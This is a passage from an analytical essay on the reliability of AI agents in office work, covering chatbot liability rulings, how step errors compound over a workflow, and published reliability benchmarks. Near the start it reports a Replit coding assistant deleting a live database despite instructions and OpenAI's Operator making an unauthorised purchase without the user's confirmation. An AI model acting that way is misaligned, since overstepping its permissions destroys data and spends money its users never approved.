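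Forbidding an action makes more sense than setting an error rate for it when the tolerable rate is too low to measure. A firm that could accept one wrongful deletion in 100,000 would need about 300,000 trials without a mistake to be reasonably confident that its agent met the target. Forbidding a rare action also costs little. In the £6 and £0.50 illustration, sending 2% of cases to a person adds 11p to the average cost of a case.

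The firm has to enforce the prohibition, ideally by withholding the permission the agent would need to break it. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase, skipping the step where the user should have confirmed it.

BMW Toronto's chatbot offered a customer C$27,162.79 for a used car, the amount the customer still owed on it. The Drive reports that a miscommunication by an employee led the chatbot to treat the debt as the dealer's offer, and that the dealer honoured the price after a call from CBC News. Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) reports that only people can now handle such deals. The rule makes sense for a dealer that buys back few cars, because the savings on staff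 time would take a long time to cover one mistake of several thousand dollars.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

The dealer paid under pressure from journalists, but courts have also held firms responsible for what their systems tell customers. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. According to another page on the website, they could not claim it after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

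The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

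That sum is a poor estimate of L. It leaves out the bad publicity and the staff time spent on months of emails and a legal dispute. Other bereaved customers may have received the same answer and never complained.

A German court went further in May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither held. The clinic said the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from accurate material. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot was a technical tool under the clinic's control and that its statements were the clinic's own commercial acts. It ordered the clinic to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for any future culpable breach.

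The two rulings have different implications for an error target. Air Canada lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care, so a firm with thorough tests and a low error rate might have had a defence. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) explains that under the German law on unfair competition, even correct programming doesn't protect the firm. One false statement can be enough to make it liable, however many correct ones surround it. After the association's warning, the clinic solved its problem with a prohibition. It told the chatbot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that blocked the word. The court took the ease of this fix as evidence that the clinic could have made it before launch.

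The German ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026). Still, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

A Chinese case shows a limit to this. A user named Liang asked an AI tool about a university, and it invented a campus, then said Liang would be compensated if the information was wrong. Sixth Tone reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected Liang's claim against the developer. Gowling WLG, another law firm, says that Chinese courts now look for fault by the provider. But the developer was offering a general tool, whereas Air Canada and the clinic were describing their own services to customers. An insurer's claims agent is much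 closer to the Air Canada and clinic cases.

### Whether agents face a higher standard than staff

Supporters of agents can object that organisations demand greater accuracy from agents than from people. The human error rates above partly support this objection. If an agent had coded the 445 Malaysian records with 90% accuracy, it would have made about 45 mistakes, compared with the human coders' 105. A hospital that rejected such an agent for its error rate and kept its human coders would have more errors in its records.

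The argument that organisations shouldn't tolerate staff errors either is a good reason to improve the work of staff, but it doesn't justify a stricter target for agents. Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* reports, for example, that a committee of MPs told the DWP to take official error as seriously as fraud.

A better reply is that an agent's error may cost more than a person's. If the two costs are L_a and L_h, the limit becomes

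e_a < (e_h × L_h + c_h − c_a) / L_a

In the £200 illustration, an agent whose errors cost £600 each would need an error rate below 1.25% instead of 3.75%. Its errors could cost more because they repeat or go unnoticed for longer. Customers may also be slower to question them. The Hamm court said that many consumers put particular trust in a computer's answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people, though it cited no survey.

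Some cite accountability as another reason, since a manager can discipline a careless clerk but not an agent. So far, courts have held the firm responsible. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome a June 2026 German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, and argue that firms should answer for AI as they do for their staff. Being equally responsible for both would give a firm no reason to prefer a clerk who makes more mistakes than an agent.

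The stricter standard is therefore reasonable when a manager can identify the extra harm it would prevent, such as a fault that would spread to every claim before anyone noticed. In the coding example, a hospital that applied the standard without identifying such a harm would accept 60 additional wrong diagnoses on 445 records.

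## Working out how errors build up over the steps of a workflow

Organisations set a tolerable error rate for whole cases, so they need a way to relate that rate to the agent's errors at each step. The usual method is the independent-step model, which assumes that failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at any other. The model is easy to use and helps with setting targets, but its forecasts of a real agent's performance can be far off.

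### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that each step goes right with probability *p*, that failures are independent, and that a case comes out right only if every step does. After the first step, a share *p* of cases is still correct. The second step goes right in a share *p* of those, which leaves p × p, and each further step multiplies the result by *p* again. After *n* steps,

success = p^n

If the steps have different success rates, the planner multiplies those rates together instead.

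| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would handle 95% of five-step claims like Laura's correctly, but only 37% of jobs with 100 steps. Its success rate falls below half at 69 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps an agent can take before its success rate drops to a chosen level *s*:

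n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With *s* at 50%, the longest manageable workflow is about 14 steps for an agent that gets 95% of steps right, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes that limit ten times as long, even though it looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps.

Multiplying the error rate per step, ε = 1 − p, by the number of steps, n, gives the average number of errors per case. When this product is small, it is also roughly the share of cases that go wrong, so 20 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each spoil about 2% of cases. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a short proof that the success rate, (1 − ε)^n, is never more than e^(−εn), so a workflow that averages one error per case succeeds at most 37% of the time.

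A planner can also work backwards from an error limit. If an insurer can tolerate errors in 3.75% of claims, as in the earlier illustration where each error cost £200, each step of a five-step workflow can go wrong at most 0.76% of the time. With 20 steps, the limit for each step is 0.19%.

An accurate estimate depends on using the same definition of a step for the success rate and the number of steps. Reading a claim and finding the policy could count as one step with a 98% success rate or two steps at 99% each, and the total would be about the same. But the estimate will be wrong if the success rate comes from a supplier's test of single tool calls and the number of steps comes from a process chart in which each box involves six calls.

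### Adding checks

So far, a single error has ruined the whole case. Suppose instead that a check after each step catches and repairs a share *d* of the errors. The error rate per step falls from ε to ε(1 − d), and success becomes

(1 − ε(1 − d))^n

An agent with a 2% error rate per step and no checks completes a 30-step workflow correctly 55% of the time. If checks repair 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.4% and success rises to 89%. If the checks can stop a case but not repair it, the agent still completes 55% of cases correctly, and most of the others go to staff.

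A check can repair only the errors it can detect. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) derives the same formula in different notation and warns that it leaves out silent errors, such as a wrong decision that has the right format and cites a plausible rule. If half the errors in the 30-step example are silent and the checks repair 80% of the other half, *d* is 40%, and the success rate falls from 89% to 70%.

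Santos also tested this in a small experiment with 40 synthetic tax cases and a five-step workflow that calculated VAT on cross-border sales. Software checked each step for missing fields, missing citations and contradictions. The workflow recovered when Santos disabled a shared tool or made the model time out, because a missing answer is easy to detect. But accuracy fell in every version of the workflow when Santos inserted a single false record in the correct format.

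### Comparing the formula with real agents

Researchers often use p^n after an experiment to explain why an agent did badly. In *Less Is More* (2026), an agent that used tools to analyse program code got 25% of its tasks right, while an alternative design with the same language model got 58%. The paper suggests compounding errors as the cause, but says that the experiment did not isolate it. By the paper's calculation, an agent with 90% accuracy per step would succeed only about 59% of the time over the agent's average of 4.8 steps. A success rate of 75% per step would match the 25% result almost exactly, but some value of *p* will match any result, so testing the explanation requires measuring step success rates separately.

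Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) measured both in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work for Postman, whose software helps engineers build and test APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to one another. They generated 13 fictional business systems, most with a storyline of 20 tasks, and also turned each task into a standalone test. In one task, a nightly data transfer has failed because a login token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the live reading and report it with its reference number.

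Wan and colleagues tested 19 models on 467 tasks and chains, five times each. In a chain, the agent receives one goal from late in the storyline and must do whatever earlier work that goal depends on. It passes only if it leaves the system in the right state and fills in an answer card correctly.

The models passed 92.9% of single tasks and 74.4% of the 20-task chains that Wan and colleagues considered clean. If the tasks had failed independently, the models would have passed only 41.4% of those chains. For two-task chains, the predicted and actual pass rates were both about 84%, so the 33-point gap developed as the chains grew longer.

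Wan and colleagues calculated the 41.4% by multiplying each model's success rates on the tasks of each fictional system, then averaging the products. Raising the overall average success rate of 92.9% to the 20th power gives only 23%. The 41.4% is higher because some combinations of model and system had success rates close to 100% on every task, so their products stayed high and raised the average. A planner who used only the overall average would have been about 18 points too pessimistic.

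The clean chains leave out two of the 11 systems with full-length storylines because no model passed their 20-task chains in 95 attempts. The grader checked intermediate work that the instructions for those chains didn't mention. A reference solution did pass, however, and Wan and colleagues leave open whether the chains were unfair or too hard. Leaving out chains that every model failed necessarily raises the average success rate, which is 60.9% with them included. The 41.4% prediction, however, covers only the other nine systems.

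Part of the gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues graded a chain on its last task, plus any earlier work that later tasks depended on, and deliberately made such dependencies rare. Successful runs on 20-task chains typically needed only 14 tool calls, fewer than one per task. If only four of the 20 tasks had affected the grade, a 92.9% success rate per task with independent failures would also have produced a 74% success rate for the chain. The experiment therefore shows that multiplying 20 success rates gives the wrong answer for these chains, but not how far the failures depart from independence.

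The failures were also very uneven. On the clean chains, 219 of 855 runs failed. In 169 of them (77%), the agent had put the system in the right state and failed only on the answer card, for example by giving a wrong value or leaving out a field. An insurance agent that did this would pay Laura the right amount but tell her the wrong one. Two of the nine systems produced 167 of these 169 failures. The published pass rates imply that the other seven systems had a success rate of about 92% on 20-task chains, which is no worse than the average for single tasks. Most of the decline therefore comes from two systems rather than from small errors building up steadily.

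Wan and colleagues also compared the models on repeated attempts at all 467 tasks and chains. The share that a model completed at least once in five attempts (pass@5) ranged from 85% to 92% across models, while the share it completed all five times (pass^5) ranged from 42% to 86%. A buyer who looked only at pass@5 would think the models were nearly interchangeable.

In the repeated attempts, failures tended to fall on the same tasks. A model with an 88% chance of success on every task would have a pass^5 of 53%, but the leading models' pass^5 was only two to four points below their average success rate. They were therefore more like the predictable claims agent than the erratic one. For the small model GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was 26 points.

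### When failures come together

Wan and colleagues' other explanation for the gap is that failures within a chain are correlated, so a model that succeeds at the early tasks tends to succeed at the later ones. If the error rate of each step stays the same, this correlation raises the chance that a whole case is handled correctly.

Suppose an agent handles 100 claims in two steps, reading the claim and calculating the payment, and gets each step wrong on ten claims. The number of claims it gets right depends on how many claims are in both sets of ten.

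| Illustration: two steps, each wrong on 10 of 100 claims | Claims with both errors | Claims with any error | Claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors always fall on the same claims | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Errors are independent | 1 | 19 | 81 |
| Errors never fall on the same claim | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The agent makes 20 errors in every row. When they pile up on the same claims, they spoil fewer of them. In general,

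chance that both steps succeed = 1 − ε₁ − ε₂ + chance that both fail

so anything that makes the two failures coincide more often also makes complete success more likely.

For longer workflows, the overall success rate can't be lower than 1 minus the sum of the step error rates, or higher than the success rate of the least reliable step. With 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the range is 80% to 99%, and the independent-step model gives 82%, close to the minimum. With 100 such steps, the range is 0% to 99%, so the overall success rate is almost impossible to estimate from the step error rates alone.

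In office work, the most likely reason for errors to be correlated is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose that nine in ten claims are clear, with an error rate of 0.2% per step, and one in ten is messy, with an error rate of 8.2% per step. The average error rate is 1% per step. Over 20 steps, the agent gets 96% of the clear claims and 18% of the messy ones right, or 88% overall. If every claim had the average error rate, it would get 82% right.

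Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond pass@1*. They argue that positively correlated errors make success on long tasks much less likely than p^n predicts, and they offer a formula for the maximum success rate. The two-step example disproves the formula. When two steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, the formula gives a maximum of 75%, but the true success rate is 90%.

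Their mistake, which sounds reasonable, is to infer that fewer runs will have no errors because correlation makes the number of errors per run more variable. They are right that the number becomes more variable, but if the average stays the same, correlation produces more runs with several errors and also more runs with none.

Khanal and colleagues' data don't support the claim. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks of different lengths and highlighted two cases that fell short of what independent errors would predict. One was Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones. They treat a long task as equivalent to four short ones, which gives a prediction of 33%. But when I apply the same calculation to all ten models, eight did better than predicted on long tasks. On medium-length tasks, which they treat as equivalent to two short ones, six of the ten did worse, one of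 them only slightly.

Neither result is strong evidence about whether errors are correlated, because the long tasks were different tasks, not longer versions of the short ones. Khanal and colleagues report that one model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first part of the job in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. They take this as a sign of correlated errors, but a simpler explanation is that the very long tasks were harder from the start.

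### When one mistake leads to another

Khanal and colleagues are right that an agent may persist in a mistake. A language model chooses its next action after reading the record of its past actions, and if that record contains errors, the model may make more. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and tested it with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

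Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this part of the study, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Some models were less accurate by then even when the record contained no errors, apparently because it was so long. All the models that answered without first writing out their reasoning did worse still as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models were less affected by the length of the record but just as affected by their own errors.

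The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Many current agents use reasoning models, so they may be less prone to the effect, but the test involved adding numbers, which is much simpler than handling a claim. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs from three more realistic agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that it is hard to say objectively which steps are wrong in such tests.

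Self-conditioning starts only after the first error, so it can't lower the success rate in the independent-step model, where any error fails the run. It matters when a workflow repairs an error and carries on, because the mistake may still be in the record that the agent reads. In the earlier example with 30 steps, a 2% error rate and checks that repair 80% of errors, the success rate was 89%. If the first error raises the error rate to 10% for the rest of the run, even after a repair, the success rate falls to 81%. This is only an illustration, because Sinha and colleagues did not test errors that had already been corrected.

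Early mistakes that lead to later ones can also distort the measurement of *p*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that faults typically entered failed runs less than a fifth of the way through, so many of the steps in a failed run may come after the first mistake. If an organisation averages over all these steps, it will underestimate how often the agent gets a step right when nothing has gone wrong yet. If it tests only single steps with no earlier work in the record, it may overestimate how well the agent does late in a long job.

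Asking the models to check their own earlier answers gave mixed results. Some improved at first but ran out of room for the conversation history sooner, and others made mistakes while checking. Showing the models only their most recent turns worked better, but this only suits tasks where the older turns no longer matter.

### The dispute over half-lives

If errors make further errors more likely, an agent should become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Some researchers have concluded the opposite from tests by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task an agent can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a person would need to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

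Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. This is the independent-step model with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 50% horizon acts as a half-life. If the hypothesis is right, an agent can reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about a quarter rather than a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

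Few organisations would accept a 50% success rate, so the length of task an agent can complete at higher success rates matters more to them. An agent with a half-life of one hour would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a human 52 seconds or less.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Its extra number, the shape, shows how risk changes over time. A shape of 1 means constant risk, and a lower one means risk falls the longer the agent has survived. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that the shape was below 1 for every model. It was typically about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

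With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take about three seconds. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better, and it implies 99% success on tasks about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right and that estimates at 99% are deeply uncertain.

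The failure rate can fall over the steps of a job even if the risk for each individual claim stays the same. In the earlier illustration with clear and messy claims, the agent fails on 1% of all claims at the first step. By the twentieth, most of the messy claims have already failed, and the agent fails on only 0.4% of all the claims that remain. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. A manager therefore can't conclude from a falling failure rate alone that an agent needs less supervision in the second half of a job.

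Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. METR's curve shows how often agents succeed on tasks of different lengths, but nobody observes the same task at two lengths. Zhao showed that the right mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce any curve of the type METR uses, even if the risk of failure rises during every task. If the curve is shallow enough, constant or falling risk can produce it too. Neither a better fit to the curve nor more data of the same kind can therefore show that risk falls during a task.

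Running each task more than once can help show how the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two separate runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to as much risk as one run of an equally hard two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed equals the chance that the long run does. If the risk rises during a task, both short runs are more likely to succeed than the long run, because neither reaches the riskier second hour. If the risk falls, the long run is more likely to succeed than both short runs.

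Zhao cites a similar comparison by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which used four runs. The task length at which a single run succeeds half the time was about 2.3 times the length at which all four runs do. If the risk of failure were constant, the ratio would have been four, so on Zhao's assumptions the result suggests that the risk rises during a task.

Zhao's own reanalysis of METR's data found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. In METR's first release, the results for all five leading models were inconsistent with constant or falling risk. In the second, so were the results for three of the five leading models for which Zhao could compare runs from different batches. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models had results inconsistent with constant or falling risk.

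These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is taken into account, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. Zhao also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. If longer tasks are a different kind of work, and their difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time they take a person, the data would look the same as if risk rose within each task. Telling these two explanations apart would require running the same task several times at several lengths.

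A manager therefore has no good reason to relax supervision halfway through a job, because the evidence that risk falls as a job goes on has not held up. The evidence that risk rises is suggestive at best.

### Using the formula to plan

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. Until there is such a theory, p^n is most useful for finding which step to improve and whether a design could meet its error limit.

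The planner should count only steps whose errors would reach the final result. An agent that opens the wrong file, notices the mistake and opens the right one has made an extra tool call but has not caused an error in the claim. The planner should measure step error rates in the workflow itself, where each step receives the output of the one before, rather than in separate tests with perfect inputs.

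Suppose an insurer measures these rates for a claim like Laura's:

| Illustration: step | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Read the claim | 0.5% |
| Check the policy | 2.5% |
| Value the loss | 1.0% |
| Record the decision | 0.2% |
| Pay | 0.1% |

The independent-step model predicts errors in 4.2% of claims. Whatever the correlation between errors, the true figure must lie between 2.5%, the error rate of the worst step, and 4.3%, the sum of all five steps' rates. The insurer's limit of 3.75% falls inside that range, so the step figures are not enough to show whether the agent meets it, but they do show what to work on. Halving the errors in the policy check would lower the maximum to 3.05%, below the limit, while making the last two steps perfect would lower it only to 4%.

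The insurer should then test whole claims and compare the result with the range. If about 2.6% are wrong, the errors are occurring mostly on the same claims, and the insurer should find out what those claims have in common so that staff can handle them. If 7% are wrong, correlation can't explain the result, so either the insurer has left out a step, such as telling the customer the result, or the agent makes more mistakes in the full workflow than it did when each step was measured separately.

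## What published tests show about agents on office work

An insurer choosing an agent will usually see published test scores long before it has results of its own. Most of these scores are averages over single attempts, so they measure accuracy but not reliability. Rabanser and colleagues, six researchers at Princeton University, have made the fullest attempt to measure reliability as well.

### How the Princeton study measures reliability

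Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them.

| Dimension | What a claims manager would want to know | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent treat the same claim the same way each time? | They repeated each task and compared the results, the actions and the cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope when a tool fails, a date format changes or a customer words a request differently? | They divided its accuracy under these conditions by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
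| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is wrong? | They asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | Another language model read the record of each task |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, leaving out safety.

The most important measure of consistency is outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the score for that task is

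(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund, and an airline's agent approves it on three attempts out of five. Then p̂ is 0.6 and the score is 0.04. Four approvals would give 0.36, and five would give 1. Five refusals would also give 1, because the formula measures sameness and not success. Of the two claims agents that were each right 90% of the time, the predictable one would score 1 and the erratic one would average about 0.71 over five attempts.

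To measure calibration, the researchers sort an agent's cases into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in band b, and N is the total. Suppose an agent is 90% confident about 60 claims and gets 54 of them right, so the gap in that band is zero. It is 70% confident about another 40 and gets 20 right, so the gap is 0.2. Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 0.92.

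Calibration alone doesn't show which claims to check, so Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination. They pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The predictability score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

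### What the study found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculations. The other is the airline part of τ-bench, in which a simulated customer asks to change a booking or get a refund. The agent passes if it leaves the database in the right state. The paper describes five attempts at each task, plus further runs with injected faults, altered data formats and reworded requests.

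Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives average scores over both benchmarks. These are five of the 15 models:

| Model and release date | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
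| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Accuracy rose much faster, but the two scores are hard to compare. Claude 3 Haiku failed five tasks in six and still scored 0.69 for reliability, partly because an agent that always fails is consistent. The gap between the reliability score and a perfect score fell by about half, from 0.31 for the oldest model to 0.15 for the newest.

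Their conclusion is better supported by consistency alone, which rose only from 0.72 to 0.77 between those two models. About four fifths of the rise in overall reliability came from predictability. The researchers also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to do a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

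The customer service tasks are closer to office work than GAIA's are. The next table compares three models on them, using Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| Customer service tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
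| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Attempts with no rule broken | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Calibration and rule compliance improved greatly over the two years. Outcome consistency barely changed, but a sample of 26 tasks is too small to say much. The published percentages fit three attempts at each task, not five (79.5% is 62 out of 78). If so, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven, so the two OpenAI models differ by only one task.

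The rules covered unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong amounts of money, identity checks, and customers who try to talk the agent out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of attempts. The average severity of these violations was 0.6 on a scale where medium harm counts as 0.5 and high harm as 1, so at least one must have been high harm. The judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as a judge has its own reliability problems.

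Most agents scored close to 1 for coping with tool failures, but this part of the test was mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. According to the published code, the test software then retried the call up to three times with improving odds, so only about 2% of calls would have failed permanently. *Claw-Eval* (2026) was much harsher, with errors or delays on up to 60% of calls. These faults hardly changed the chance that an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts, but they sharply reduced the chance that it succeeded all three times. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, but at the highest fault rate it passed only 56.5% of tasks on all three attempts.

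Reworded requests hurt agents' performance more than broken tools did in the Princeton study. The researchers rewrote each request the way a hurried customer might type it, with abbreviations, typos and missing words. Some models did almost as well as before, but others did noticeably worse, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can start the agent on a completely different search.

The study also used only one scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop) for each benchmark, and a different scaffold could change the scores. Its two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do. GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 for reliability on customer service but 0.79 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, so a buyer shouldn't treat either figure as a property of GPT-5.5 itself.

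### Whether capable agents become reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy until agents are at or near 100% accuracy. They accept that the separate measurement would be redundant at that point, because an agent that gets everything right is also perfectly consistent, and it can be well calibrated just by reporting full confidence. But models are far from that level on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. At lower accuracy, agents with the same average can differ in reliability as much as the two claims agents did.

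Their own data support the reply. Three of the 15 agents had accuracy between 49% and 53%, with overall reliability of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80.

But some of what the study counts as reliability follows from accuracy. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would have a calibration score equal to its accuracy, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would be its error rate. Some of Google's models come close to this on the customer service tasks. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Flash with an accuracy of 59.0% and a calibration score of 0.60, and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 80.8% and 0.81. Their discrimination scores were 0.53 and 0.52, barely better than guessing. The newer model seems to be better calibrated mainly because it makes fewer mistakes, and its confidence would be almost no help to a manager deciding which cases to review. GPT-5.5 was about as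 accurate as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it scored 0.89 on calibration and 0.72 on discrimination.

Newer data suggest that reliability can improve quickly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business workflow tasks. Average accuracy rose from 46% for GPT-5.2 to 58% for GPT-6 Astra, while pass^20, the estimated chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20, rose from 12% to 47%. If GPT-6 Astra had a 58% chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row would be about 1 in 50,000. It must therefore succeed almost every time on close to half the tasks and fail often on the rest, like the predictable claims agent.

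Other capable models in the same test were far less consistent. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20 was only 18%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87% at least once and had a pass^20 of 22%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on accuracy and second on pass^20, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 48%. These pass^20 figures are slightly too high because they are estimated by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 44 tasks, or 9%, compared with its estimate of 12%.

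Results from tests in other fields are similarly mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models were more likely to repeat a success on tasks within their reach in mathematics, programming and computer security, but not on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks all five times, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. A team that can check several attempts would do better with Claude Opus 5.5, while a claims department that pays on the first attempt would probably want GPT-6 Astra for its consistency.

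Reliability can also improve while the model stays the same. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) looked for situations that had preceded an agent's failures, then added instructions or blocked certain actions when those situations arose again. On 87 programming and system administration tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of succeeding twice in a row rose from 64.4% to 73.6%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts changed by only 1.2 points. Agarwal and Jain work for Failproof AI, which, judging by its name, may have a commercial interest in the result. But they also ran a randomised comparison, in which the agent succeeded on 61% of eligible tasks with their instructions and 36% with dummy instructions given at the same moments.

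More capable agents are therefore somewhat more reliable, and recent gains in capability may have improved reliability a good deal. But the improvement is so uneven that a buyer can't infer an agent's reliability from its accuracy, and certainly not from its best attempt.

### Tests of professional work

Several tests use tasks from professional work, and most measure the quality of a single attempt. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other experts compared the models' output with a human professional's without knowing which was which. In updated results, the experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's about 74% of the time.

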